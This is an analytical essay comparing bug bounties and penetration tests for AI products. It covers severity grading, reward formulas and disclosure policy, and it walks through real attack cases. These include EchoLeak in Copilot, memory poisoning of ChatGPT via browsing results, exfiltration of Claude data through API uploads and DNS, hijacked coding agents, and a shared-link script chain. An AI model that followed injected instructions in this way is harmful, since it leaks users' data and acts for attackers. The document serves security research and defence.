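Google excluded a much broader range of reports for Antigravity, its coding tool. Willison (2025), a programmer who follows prompt injection closely, noted that Google's list of known issues included data exfiltration and the running of an attacker's code through injection via the tool's browser agent. Researchers therefore could not claim a reward for reporting either. Google said it was working on repairs. Publishing such a list saves researchers from spending weeks on a report that cannot earn a reward, but it also removes the incentive to find worse variants before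 the repairs are made.

### Grading the harm

If Ben's report survives the duplicate check, the firm grades its severity. As of November 2024, Microsoft used a severity table for AI systems that graded a prompt injection mainly by what the victim has to do. An injection is Critical if it steals another user's data or acts on their behalf without that user doing anything. It is Important, one grade lower, if the victim has to click on something. If the attacker can only change what the model writes, Microsoft treats the report as a content issue and assesses it separately.

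The attack on Anna looks Critical by this standard, because her mail program loads the image without a click. Her request for a summary probably doesn't count as user interaction, since it was normal use of the product and Microsoft's example of interaction is "one or more clicks". If engineers then stop the mail program from loading images, an attacker needs Anna to click a link, and the remaining flaw drops to Important, even though the model is just as likely to follow hidden instructions as before.

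When an attack extracts information about a model or its training data, Microsoft grades it by how sensitive that information is. Copying a confidential model is Critical, for example, and reconstructing confidential training records is Important, but both are Low if the material is public. Such an attack counts only if its result is sufficiently accurate. Microsoft's grades also reflect how easy a flaw is to exploit. This seems a more sensible way to handle unreliable attacks than a fixed threshold, because a report of an attack that rarely works can get a lower grade instead of being excluded.

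Google's panel starts from the most dangerous attack it can think of, even if the researcher missed it. If Ben had shown only that he could steal a newsletter, the panel could still grade his report on the theft of a reset link. It lowers the grade when an attack depends on other flaws that nobody has found yet, or on very unlikely behaviour by the user. OpenAI's security programme usually starts from a standard rating scale maintained by its platform, Bugcrowd, and may change the result at its sole discretion. It promises researchers a detailed explanation when it lowers a grade, and pays nothing for findings with the lowest grade.

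Jailbreaks have no common severity scale. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) reports that Anthropic proposed one on 30 June 2026, modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates conventional flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic was drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

### From the security team to the product team

The security engineer now has to find the people who can repair the flaw. Wang and colleagues explain that one report can become several bug entries in the firm's internal records, because different teams may own different parts of the problem. Ben's report might go to three teams: the one that decides which images the mail program loads, the one that controls which messages the assistant may search, and the one that trains the model. The first team could finish in a week while the third is still deciding what to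 do.

Meanwhile, Google's panel votes on the reward. It needs a quorum and agreement, and it pays the higher amount when it is unsure of the impact. The panel can still decide that the report is a duplicate or out of scope, so the security engineer's acceptance does not guarantee payment.

Google follows a different order for its Chrome browser. According to *Life of a Security Issue*, a guide from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, a report joins the panel's queue once the developer has marked the flaw as fixed. The panel also considers whether the researcher proposed a patch. Google's finance department then enrols the researcher in its payment system, if necessary, and arranges the payment.

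A payment is therefore poor evidence of a repair. Chrome normally pays only after a developer has changed the code, but Google's main programme may pay just because its panel believed the report.

### OpenAI's reward formula of November 2026

On 2 November 2026, OpenAI raised the rewards in its security programme and published worked examples of how it would calculate them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex or the programming interface can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. Exceptional critical flaws can still earn up to $100,000, a maximum that OpenAI had earlier raised from $20,000.

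Three bonuses can raise the base reward. Punto Informatico gives a factor of 1.30 for a flaw in a recently launched feature, which OpenAI pays during short campaigns, and 1.15 for a high-quality report. The third bonus depends on the researcher's tier in a five-level loyalty programme, whose top level is called "31337", hacker spelling for "elite". For an exceptional flaw with all three bonuses, OpenAI's example comes to $171,925:

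$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

The last factor, 1.15 for loyalty, is inferred from the total, since the first two bonuses bring the reward to $149,500 and $171,925 is exactly 1.15 times that. A second example in Clubic's report supports this. OpenAI valued a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click at $51,577, up from $6,500. The same three factors turn a base of $30,000 into $51,577.50.

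OpenAI multiplies the factors. If it added the percentages instead, the first example would come to only $160,000. Assuming newcomers get no loyalty bonus, one who reported the same exceptional flaw equally well would get $149,500, which is $22,425 less than a researcher at the top tier. But most of the increase comes from the base rewards. For the account takeover, the new base alone is more than four times the old reward.

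Both examples are illustrations, and OpenAI has not reported paying either amount. The security firm Parameter Labs received much less, $5,000, for a flaw that let outsiders read private chats, according to Punto Informatico. Google's usual reward is also well below its advertised maximum. After Google raised its top reward to $101,010 in July 2024, flaws graded high or critical earned $7,558 on average, according to Wang and colleagues.

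OpenAI applied the new reward ranges to reports still awaiting payment. It also promised to make up any difference on rewards paid in the 30 days before the announcement. Without such a promise, researchers who expect an increase have a reason to delay their reports.

The new amounts apply to the security programme, but Ben's attack might fall under the safety programme. When the safety programme launched, the journalist Tom Quinn reported rewards of up to $7,500 for flaws in OpenAI's agents. Which programme covers Ben's report could therefore affect his reward more than any bonus.

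### Repair and retest

Microsoft prioritises repairs of critical and important flaws in its online services. At Google, the time a repair takes also depends on its complexity and the product team's other priorities. Google's *Life of a Reward* explains that even when a researcher sees only a simple thank-you, engineers may be looking for the root cause and for variants of the reported attack. Google says it gets most of the value of its programme from this work.

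Blocking only the image in Ben's report would be an incomplete fix, so engineers searching for variants would also try the link, and would test calendar invitations and shared documents as well as e-mail. They would also look for the firm's other products that use the same model and the same code for displaying answers.

Google marks a report as Fixed only after a security engineer has verified the repair, and it invites the researcher to test it as well. Repairs to ordinary code are easy to check. For example, a few tests will confirm that the mail program no longer loads images from unknown addresses. A change to the model is much harder to check. If Ben's e-mail fails in all of 59 retests, he can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 5%. At a rate of 5%, an attacker who sends 50 e-mails would still have a good chance of succeeding at least once.

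To confirm that the weakness is gone, a firm also has to test other wordings and other ways the data could get out, and repeat the tests whenever it changes the model. According to Pogorelec, OpenAI's engineers already use its models to reproduce flaws and test repairs. Such automation could make thousands of retests affordable. Some repairs have failed after the firm declared them complete.

### What the public gets to see

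Ben can now ask for permission to publish. On Google's site for bounty hunters, only reports marked as Fixed are eligible for publication, and Google checks each one and may decline it. Chrome reports become public automatically 14 weeks after the flaw is closed as fixed. OpenAI's security programme requires researchers to keep the details confidential until it releases them, which it aims to do within 90 days of receiving a report.

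That aim may conflict with another OpenAI policy. OpenAI (2025) promises to acknowledge reports within three business days, and asks researchers not to publicise a flaw until it is repaired or sufficiently mitigated. If the model needs retraining, this may take longer than 90 days. It is unclear which policy would then apply.

Many repaired flaws in hosted AI products never get a CVE number, which identifies an entry in the public catalogue that security staff use to track software flaws. OpenAI generally assigns these numbers to flaws in software it distributes, not to flaws on its own servers. It also excludes jailbreaks and other problems with model behaviour. The policy makes some sense because users of a website have no update to install, but outsiders often cannot find out that ChatGPT had a particular flaw unless the researcher writes about it.

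The public record is therefore selective. Google's site leaves out reports that the company rejected or has not yet dealt with, so it makes repair look more common than it is. Researchers' blogs probably make repair look rarer than it is, because a dispute makes a better story than a quick repair.

### A report that triage staff closed within an hour

Rehberger's attack on Claude led to a dispute of this kind. Anthropic had recently given internet access to Claude's code interpreter, an isolated computer on which the model runs programs. By default, the interpreter could reach only a short list of approved sites, mostly sources of software packages. The first entry was Anthropic's own programming interface.

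Customers can upload files through that interface, and each file goes to the account whose access key accompanies the upload. Rehberger realised that an attacker could supply their own key. In his demonstration, a user asks Claude to summarise a document in which the attacker has hidden instructions. Claude follows them, retrieves the user's latest conversation from its memory of past chats, and saves it as a file. It then runs a short program that uploads the file to the attacker's account. An attacker could take up to 30 megabytes per upload and could repeat the process with other files.

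Rehberger reported the attack through HackerOne on 25 October 2025. An hour later, triage staff closed the report as explicitly out of scope, calling it a model safety issue. Rehberger disagreed, writing, "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." Anthropic's documentation warned that someone could trick Claude into sending data to malicious third parties, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if necessary. But Rehberger pointed out that users could easily assume the default list of sites was safe.

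Rehberger published his findings but withheld the exact text of the attack. On 30 October, Anthropic told him that data exfiltration of this kind was in scope after all and that the report should have stayed open, and blamed a fault in its process. SecurityWeek also reported that the reversal came after publication. Rehberger mentions neither a payment nor a repair in his account.

Anthropic was right to reverse the decision, because the attack lets a stranger steal a user's data and Rehberger proposed a specific repair in ordinary code. The repair would let the interpreter reach only the logged-in user's account. Claude might still follow hidden instructions, but it could no longer use this route to send the results to an attacker.

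Anthropic had handled a similar report from Rehberger much better five months earlier. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes how he hijacked Anthropic's coding agent and got data out through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. An attacker can hide stolen data in the name that the agent looks up. He reported the flaw on 26 May 2025, and it was quickly rated High, with a CVSS score of 7.1. Anthropic reported a repair eleven days later, on 6 June, and the flaw got a CVE number.

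Both attacks used prompt injection to steal data through an ordinary network feature, so it is hard to justify the difference in treatment by the attacks themselves. The second report may have reached someone who saw a manipulated model and thought the exclusion for model safety applied. One hour would have left little time to reproduce an attack that Rehberger himself had struggled to repeat.

The mistake also weakened Anthropic's control over publication, because a researcher whose report is judged out of scope has much less reason to wait for a repair than one whose report is still open. Rehberger's description of the method was public within five days. Willison (2026) reported in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that in January 2026 a firm called Prompt Armor used the same upload route to steal files through Claude Cowork, another of Anthropic's agents.

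## How does a bug bounty differ from a penetration test?

In a bug bounty, outsiders decide what to attack, when to start and how long to keep trying. In a penetration test, the firm agrees on the targets and timing with hired testers, and pays them whether or not they find anything.

The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, from the US standards institute NIST, defines penetration testing as security testing in which assessors mimic real attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network. Most tests look for combinations of flaws that give an attacker more access than any single flaw would.

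NIST divides a penetration test into four phases. During planning, the firm and the testers agree on rules and goals, which management approves in writing. During discovery, the testers gather information about the target and compare what they find with lists of known vulnerabilities. They then attack. If an attack succeeds, they often return to discovery, because they can see new targets with their new access. Reporting runs alongside the other phases and usually ends with a document that describes the flaws, rates the risk and recommends repairs.

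Suppose the maker of Anna's assistant hires three testers for two weeks. If the company wants to know what a stranger could do, it tells them little more than where to find the product. If it is worried about a dishonest employee, it gives them an employee's access. It could also give them the source code and a realistic test mailbox with 30,000 messages. The testers might then see within a day that the mail program loads images from any address, which Ben had to work out from the outside.

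AI developers often call this kind of work red teaming, but they use the term loosely. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, question what it means and argue that firms come close to "security theater" when they present it as a remedy for every risk. Readers therefore learn little from a firm's claim to have red-teamed a model unless the firm also explains who tested it, for how long and with what access.

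### The two arrangements side by side

| | Penetration test | Bug bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Typically one to four weeks | Open-ended, though the firm can pause or close it |
| Testers | A small team chosen by the firm | Anyone who accepts the rules, or invited researchers |
| Access to internals | Whatever the firm grants | Usually the same as any customer's |
| Payment | For time | For qualifying flaws |
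| Coverage | The systems named in the plan | Whatever researchers choose within the scope |
| Confidentiality | The report normally stays with the client | Researchers can often ask to publish after the repair |
| Retesting | By the same team, if the contract includes it | By anyone at any time, but nobody has to |
| What the buyer receives | One report with risk ratings and advice | Separate reports of individual flaws |

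The typical duration is only a rule of thumb from GuardsArm, a security vendor. An open-ended bounty can still be restricted. SecurityWeek reports that Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty for open-source software.

The difference in payment probably matters most. A hired tester who spends three days on an unpromising part of the product and finds nothing still gets the full fee, while a bounty hunter earns nothing. Bounty hunters therefore have reason to look where flaws are easy to find or well paid. Cobalt's *Pentesting vs Bug Bounty* points out that bounty hunters get no specific instructions on what to test, and describes their work as covering more surface without going into depth. Cobalt sells penetration tests, and its claim about depth does not fit the best AI reports. Rehberger's attack on Claude, for example, depended on a close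 understanding of how the code interpreter and Anthropic's file uploads worked together.

Some firms effectively have to commission penetration tests. According to Cobalt, companies in regulated industries use them to meet requirements such as the payment card industry's security standard. A test produces a report that an auditor can read, whereas a bounty produces no equivalent document about the product as a whole.

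### What it means when nobody reports a flaw

Testers who find nothing can still give the firm a useful list of the parts they attacked, the methods they tried and the defences that held. NIST's guide calls for testers to keep logs, but it calls for a report of unsuccessful tactics only when they try to trick employees into revealing information. A firm that wants the full list should require it in the contract. For an AI product, the list should also include the model version and the number of attempts with each wording.

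But Ben has no reason to tell anyone that he spent a weekend testing the assistant's calendar feature and found nothing. If the firm receives no reports about the calendar for a year, the feature may be sound, or nobody may have looked at it.

Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 50% chance that the calendar feature has a serious flaw. If it hires testers who would find such a flaw 80% of the time, and they find nothing, that chance drops to about 17%. Suppose instead that it relies on a bounty with equally skilled researchers, but there is only a 25% chance that any of them will try the calendar that year. After a year without reports, the chance of a flaw is still about 44%.

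The six rewards that OpenAI's safety programme paid over three months are hard to interpret for the same reason. OpenAI could learn more from its own records, since a steady flow of rejected reports about a feature would at least show that people were testing it. PentesterLab's *Pentest vs Bug Bounty!* argues that a bounty gives more assurance the more the firm pays. This is plausible up to a point, but a high reward only makes it more likely that someone looked.

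### How long does a flaw wait?

NIST says one penetration test a year may be enough, because tests are expensive and can damage running systems. It recommends cheaper automated scans between tests. If the yearly test catches every flaw, a flaw introduced on a random date will have been in the product for six months on average, and at most twelve, when the test finds it.

If researchers in a bounty find the flaw at a constant monthly rate r, the average wait is 1/r months, so the bounty is faster than the penetration test only if r exceeds one in six. The average wait is four months at a rate of one in four and a year at one in twelve.

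Even when the average waits are equal, the two methods have different risks. With r at one in six, researchers find half of all flaws within about four months, but about 14% are still undiscovered after a year. The yearly test leaves no flaw undiscovered for more than a year. A firm that uses both methods would cut the average wait to about 3.4 months, because the wait ends as soon as either method finds the flaw.

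Real tests miss flaws, however. If each test has a probability q of finding a given flaw, the average wait becomes 12/q − 6 months. That is nine months if q is 80%, and eighteen if it is 50%. At 50%, a bounty is faster as soon as r exceeds one in eighteen. The formula probably underestimates the wait, since it assumes each year's test is independent of the others. A team that missed a flaw because it didn't know the technique may well miss it again, which is a good reason to change testers.

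The assumption that r is constant is just as weak, because researchers move between products and features. Suppose half of a product's flaws are in a popular new feature, where r is one in two, and half are in a neglected one, where r is one in fifty. The average r is 0.26, well above one in six. But a flaw takes an average of two months to find in the new feature and fifty in the neglected one, so the average across all the flaws is 26 months.

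OpenAI's figures suggest that bounty activity varies. Its programme had rewarded 209 submissions by March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025). Infosecurity Magazine's total of 409 a year later implies that the pace rose from about nine a month to nearly seventeen. OpenAI had raised its top reward fivefold in March 2025, which may have attracted researchers, but it also kept releasing products, so there may have been more flaws to find. These totals are not enough to calculate r, because nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws there were.

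### When the product changes faster than the test

Updates make a yearly test less useful. Suppose a supplier replaces its model every three months, and each model has a weakness that the next one doesn't. A yearly test has a 25% chance of falling within those three months. A bounty with r at one in six has about a 39% chance of finding the weakness before the model is replaced, even though both methods take the same average time to find flaws that stay in the product.

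Microsoft's internal AI red team works much like a group of penetration testers, although its members are employees. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations covering over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. Microsoft used break-fix cycles for its Phi-3 language models, in which red teamers attack, developers strengthen the model, and the red teamers attack again. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider repeated rounds more effective than a single one, partly because a repair can introduce new risks.

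The team also built PyRIT, an open-source tool that generates and runs attacks automatically. Testers can use it to repeat an attack often enough to estimate its chance of success. Bullwinkel and colleagues still want people to choose the targets and design the more complicated attacks. They expect the work of securing AI systems will "never be complete", because a model that reads untrusted text may always produce whatever an attacker wants.

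One operation shows what salaried testers can do with enough time. They first learned the names of internal functions by prompting the model in a language for which it had little training data. Next, they planted instructions that made the model write a script calling those functions. Finally, they ran the script and extracted private user data. A bounty hunter could have done the same, but might have earned nothing for the first two steps.

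Another operation found a flaw that had little to do with the model, and testers who had concentrated on prompts would have missed it. A video-processing service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program, which let an attacker reach the service's internal resources by uploading a crafted file. Microsoft updated the program and isolated it from the network.

### Testing before release

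A firm can give hired testers a product before release, so that they find some flaws before users are exposed to them. An ordinary bounty starts only once outsiders can use the product, though in 2024 Anthropic invited bounty hunters to test an unreleased safeguard.

The best-documented cases of early access involve government testers, who are not hired by the developer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work with two such bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). From May 2025, UK AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, both released that summer. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of the safeguards, model versions with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched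 off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

The UK AISI and OpenAI teams met about once a week. UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and UK AISI tried again. This produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to changes in the product's configuration, and others to further training of the classifiers that screen content.

A drawback of such access is that, as OpenAI acknowledges, some of the failures would have been much harder for a real attacker to find, especially if OpenAI kept banning the attacker's accounts. A firm must therefore judge separately how serious a flaw is and how likely an outsider is to reach it. Bounty hunters start with a customer's access, so a successful report from one of them is some evidence that outsiders can reach the flaw.

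CAISI also got early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped its team understand the system's architecture, but the team red-teamed the released version. They found two conventional vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless because other protections blocked them. They then combined these with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

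CAISI's testers found two vulnerabilities that turned out to be harmless on their own, but they could keep going because their pay did not depend on the outcome. A bounty hunter might have given up at that point. OpenAI concluded that continuing collaborations can yield more than one-off evaluations before a release. That seems right for products that change often, although OpenAI was assessing its own partnership.

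### OpenAI's hired and internal testers

OpenAI also pays outside firms to attack its systems. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) announced that SpecterOps, a security company, would run continuous simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. Like penetration testers, SpecterOps works under an agreement, but it doesn't wait the usual year between tests. In December 2025, OpenAI said the job of its outside red teams was to try to get past all of its defences. It has published little about what either group found.

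OpenAI has been more open about its internal testing. In 2026 it began building what it calls a Defense Factory, in which AI agents search for flaws, reproduce them in isolated copies of its systems, find the responsible team and prepare fixes for people to review. OpenAI's president, Brockman, writes in *The Defender's Window* that the company's models continuously probe its systems for attack paths. He also advises other firms to give their agents old bounty reports and test results, and have them look for related flaws elsewhere in the code.

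The project grew out of an emergency effort described in OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing*. Over 250 people worked across more than 100 service areas and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence* reports that OpenAI assigned a quarter of its product engineers to the effort.

The agents identified 37% of findings as duplicates and reproduced 19.5% on a running system. Some of the findings they did not reproduce were presumably false alarms, but they may have been unable to reproduce others only because the copy of the system was incomplete, a problem OpenAI says it had to work through. OpenAI reported these figures itself and did not give the total number of findings.

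Follow-up checks also showed that some repairs were in the code but had not reached every server. Teams often treat a flaw as fixed once the code has changed, so OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* recommends an independent retest of the live system. A bounty hunter already tests the live product and would notice if the old attack still worked.

If an internal system checked everything once a month and missed nothing, a flaw would go undetected for only two weeks on average, and few bounty programmes could find flaws that quickly. Outsiders would still be useful for finding any flaws a real system missed. OpenAI's account of the Defense Factory covers code, servers and access rights but doesn't mention prompt injection, so it is unclear how much the system would help with an attack like the one on Anna.

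### One team under both arrangements

OpenAI announced in November 2026 that its next internal effort will include researchers from Cathedral Systems, a young security company. About a month earlier, Cathedral had used Anthropic's bug bounty to report that it had broken into Anthropic's systems. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's researchers had tried for a few days without success. Their AI agents then got in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours, and reached meeting transcripts, salary information and internal messages.

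Anthropic said it had detected some of the activity through its monitoring before the report arrived, and that it cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a Washington Post report.

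Outsiders can't easily tell who was right, but a contract would have left less to argue about. In the planning phase of a penetration test, Anthropic could have specified which data the testers might open, what they had to log and when they had to stop. It would also have had to deal with the suppliers, since NIST tells testers to check that their targets belong to the client. But Anthropic might never have thought to include that business software in the plan.

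### Has anyone compared the two on the same AI product?

No published study appears to compare a bug bounty with a penetration test on the same AI product. Bullwinkel and colleagues draw only on Microsoft's internal work. Walshe and Simpson, in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, examined the costs and benefits of bounties with data from two platforms, but their data end in 2019, before the current chatbots existed. HackerOne, which sells bounty services, claims in *Bug Bounty vs. Penetration Testing* that bounties can find more vulnerabilities over time. This is not very surprising, because bounties run for years and penetration tests for weeks.

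The closest evidence comes from web browsers. In Chromium and Firefox, outside bounty hunters and internal security teams found noticeably different kinds of flaw, which suggests that each group finds some flaws the other misses. The same may be true of AI products, though internal teams are not the same as hired penetration testers.

OpenAI's published numbers can't settle the question either. The 53 issues it closed in one day may include flaws it already knew about, because staff began by collecting existing findings. People with far less access found the 409 rewarded vulnerabilities over almost three years.

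A fair comparison of bug bounties and penetration tests would be hard to design. A firm could freeze one version of its assistant, plant twenty known flaws, spend the same sum on hired testers and on bounty rewards, and count the flaws each group found. But freezing the product would remove the frequent changes that make an ongoing bounty useful.

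## Which attack paths have outside researchers found in AI products?

Most well-documented attacks on AI products cross a trust boundary, where content from a less trusted source reaches something with more access. In the attack on Anna, a stranger's e-mail reaches an assistant that can search her mailbox. In real products, researchers have crossed such boundaries with web pages, code repositories, shared chats and an uploaded picture. Some of these attacks worked because a model followed hidden instructions, while others would have worked on almost any website.

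Two of the most serious attacks of 2026 earned bounties of $5,000 and $6,500. Most of the others seem to have no public record of a payment. Many of the finders are security firms that benefit from publicity, so published reports probably overrepresent dramatic attacks.

### A stranger's e-mail in an office assistant

The closest real counterpart to the attack on Anna is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security firm Aim reported to Microsoft in January 2025. The attacker controlled only the text of one e-mail to an employee of the target company.

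Copilot answers a question by looking up relevant mail and documents and giving them to the model along with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A stranger's e-mail can therefore reach the model together with internal files, and a flaw in Copilot let the e-mail's text direct what happened to those files. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), an attacker could automatically extract any data in Copilot's context, which is the material given to the model.

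Microsoft had defences against attacks of this sort, but Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that the attack chained several bypasses. One evaded a classifier meant to detect injected instructions, and another got around a filter that removes links from Copilot's answers. Both defences had to recognise an attack by its appearance, which an attacker can change.

Aim called EchoLeak a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to click on anything. Someone still has to ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the e-mail, but that is normal use of the product, like Anna's request for a summary.

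Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May 2025, about four months after the report. It rated the flaw critical, with a CVSS score of 9.3 out of 10, and found no evidence of malicious use, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025). Although customers had nothing to install, Microsoft gave the flaw a CVE number and published an advisory, which OpenAI generally does not do for flaws on its own servers. There seems to be no public record of a bounty.

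In its advisory, Microsoft called the flaw "AI command injection", by analogy with older flaws such as those that let an attacker run database commands through a search box. The comparison is useful but a little too reassuring, because a programmer can fix those older flaws in the code.

Aim also claimed to have found the first zero-click AI vulnerability, but Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, called it an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. In all of them, a model had access to private data, read text from an attacker, and had some way of sending data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Usually, the data leaves when the victim clicks a link the model has written. EchoLeak went further by getting past Microsoft's filters and needing no click.

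### Instructions that stay in an assistant's memory

EchoLeak needed Copilot to retrieve the hostile e-mail each time. An attacker can do more lasting damage if the assistant saves the instructions.

Tenable, a security company, found that ChatGPT's memory feature was on by default. The model can save a note when the user asks or when it rates something as important. ChatGPT adds saved notes to the model's input in later conversations, so a hostile note can affect chats unrelated to the page it came from.

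Tenable's researchers showed how an attacker could plant such a note from a web page, and Express Computer's *Seven Critical Vulnerabilities Open ChatGPT to Data Theft and Hijacking* describes the steps. The attacker hides instructions in website text they control, perhaps only a comment under a blog post. ChatGPT used a separate system, SearchGPT, to read web pages and report back. The hidden instructions could make SearchGPT include further instructions in its report, which ChatGPT would read as part of its own conversation. ChatGPT could then save them to memory, where they stayed until someone removed them.

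Using a separate system for browsing was not enough to protect ChatGPT, because ChatGPT still treated that system's output as trusted. A model's summary of a stranger's text is no safer than the text itself, since the summary may contain the stranger's instructions.

Memory also makes unreliable attacks more dangerous. Suppose an attacker reaches the victim only once but saves an instruction that leaks something in 10% of later chats. If the chats are independent, the chance of at least one leak over thirty chats is about 96%.

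Tenable listed seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques, several of which had long been known from other websites. For example, ChatGPT trusted links that passed through Microsoft's Bing search engine, although such links can hide their real destination. A formatting fault could hide instructions from the user while leaving them visible to the model. Tenable's advisory *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface*, rated High severity, describes a ChatGPT link that contained a prewritten question. The site submitted the question as soon as the victim clicked the link. A confirmation button would have stopped that attack without any change to the model.

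Tenable's *HackedGPT* demonstrates the theft of private information from ChatGPT's memories and chat history. The researchers did most of their testing on ChatGPT-4o but reported that the vulnerabilities were also present in GPT-5. OpenAI had fixed some of them by the time Tenable published, and others remained open. As with EchoLeak, the public accounts mention no bounty.

### Coding agents that run an attacker's commands

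A coding agent usually has more power than a chatbot. It reads files and web pages, writes code, and often runs commands on a computer that holds the developer's passwords and access keys.

In August 2025, Rehberger published a report on such tools nearly every day. By the middle of the month, he had covered ChatGPT, Codex, Anthropic's connectors, Cursor, Amp, Devin, OpenHands, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google Jules (Willison, *The Summer of Johann*, 2025). *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), a later conference paper on the project, reports over two dozen previously unknown vulnerabilities, all of which an attacker could exploit through indirect prompt injection. Some let the attacker steal data without the user clicking anything, run arbitrary code or, in some agents, plant instructions that persisted in long-term memory.

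In these cases, the attacker controls something the agent reads while it works, and the agent wrongly treats it as an instruction from the developer. The possible harm depends on the agent's permissions. Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up*, Rehberger's own list, includes leaked access tokens in OpenHands, data theft from Cursor through a diagram tool, and remote code execution in GitHub Copilot, which lets an outsider run programs on the developer's machine. Rehberger also spent $500 testing Devin.

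One finding in the list was much more conventional. An Anthropic program that gives models access to files was supposed to limit that access to permitted folders, but it checked file paths improperly, a mistake programmers have made on web servers for decades.

Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) says that vendors fixed many of the flaws, though some vendors did not respond. It is unclear how many reports earned a bounty. The series is strong evidence that weakness to prompt injection was common, because one researcher found it in many products. It is weaker evidence that there were many different attack paths, since most of the reports combined the same injection with a different tool.

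A flaw in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, led to a similar result without deceiving the model. Developers keep parallel versions of their code in named branches. Codex used the branch name while preparing a task and did not stop commands hidden in the name from running. Tyler Jespersen of BeyondTrust's Phantom Labs, who found the flaw, said an attacker could steal the token Codex uses to log in to GitHub on the victim's behalf (The Hacker News, 2026). In a shared repository, the flaw could affect several users.

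This was ordinary command injection, and OpenAI could fix it by treating the branch name only as a name. TechRadar confirms that OpenAI fixed the flaw, but neither outlet mentions a bounty.

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the firm Novee presented critical flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The attacker only had to open an issue on GitHub, a public note normally used to report a bug or request a feature. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reports that a single malicious issue could lead to stolen credentials, code execution and a supply chain compromise, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install.

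Novee found the flaws in the vendors' own repositories, with the agents in their default configuration, so customer carelessness is unlikely to explain them. All three vendors released mitigations, but other organisations with similar settings may still be at risk. It is not clear whether Novee received any bounties.

### A shared link that opened private chats

In October 2026, the security firm Parameter found that a link to a shared ChatGPT conversation could give an attacker control of the reader's account. The flaw was in the web page around the model, so the attack did not require the model to violate its instructions.

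In *Do the Math*, Goyal (2026) explains the attack from the finder's side. ChatGPT's Preview feature can display a piece of code as a small working web page. Since the code may come from anyone, ChatGPT runs it in a sandbox, a locked-down frame with a different web address. Code in that frame cannot read the surrounding ChatGPT page. Parameter's team wondered what the frame could still communicate with.

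When a conversation contained an interactive graph, ChatGPT loaded MathLive, an open-source library that can display an on-screen keyboard for formulas. MathLive accepted messages about the keyboard's layout from any frame, and the layout could contain HTML, the language of web pages. The sandboxed preview could therefore send a layout containing the attacker's content, which MathLive would insert into the main page.

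That content created another frame, which had no sandbox and was treated by the browser as part of chatgpt.com. ChatGPT had one more defence, a list of sites from which its pages could load scripts. YouTube was on the list, and one of its services could return attacker-chosen text as a script. The attacker's code then ran with the reader's full access to ChatGPT.

The researchers used only accounts they controlled. Their code listed the victim's conversations, opened one that the victim had never shared, and sent a small part of it to their server. They said the code could also take any other action through the account.

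They needed several attempts to turn the flaw into a practical attack. Their first version required the victim to connect a special ChatGPT app. They then tried an attachment, but the graph disappeared when they shared the conversation, and without it there was no keyboard to receive the messages. Finally, they put the graph and the preview into the same conversation. The most reliable version required the victim to open the link and click Preview once. In a later version, the preview opened automatically, and Goyal reports repeating this successfully three times.

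Parameter reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 October. OpenAI reproduced it, raised its severity from P2 to P1 on 21 October, and had repaired both web versions of ChatGPT by 26 October. *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (The Hacker News, 2026) traces the attack to the missing sender check, the HTML in the keyboard message, and the frame without a sandbox. Blocking YouTube would not have fully fixed the flaw, because a preview could still have put content into the main page.

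MathLive released its own fix later, in version 0.111.2 on 31 October, which by default makes the keyboard accept messages only from its own site, according to Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026). Parameter had published the details on 28 October, so other websites that used MathLive with its old settings may have been exposed to a publicly known attack for three days.

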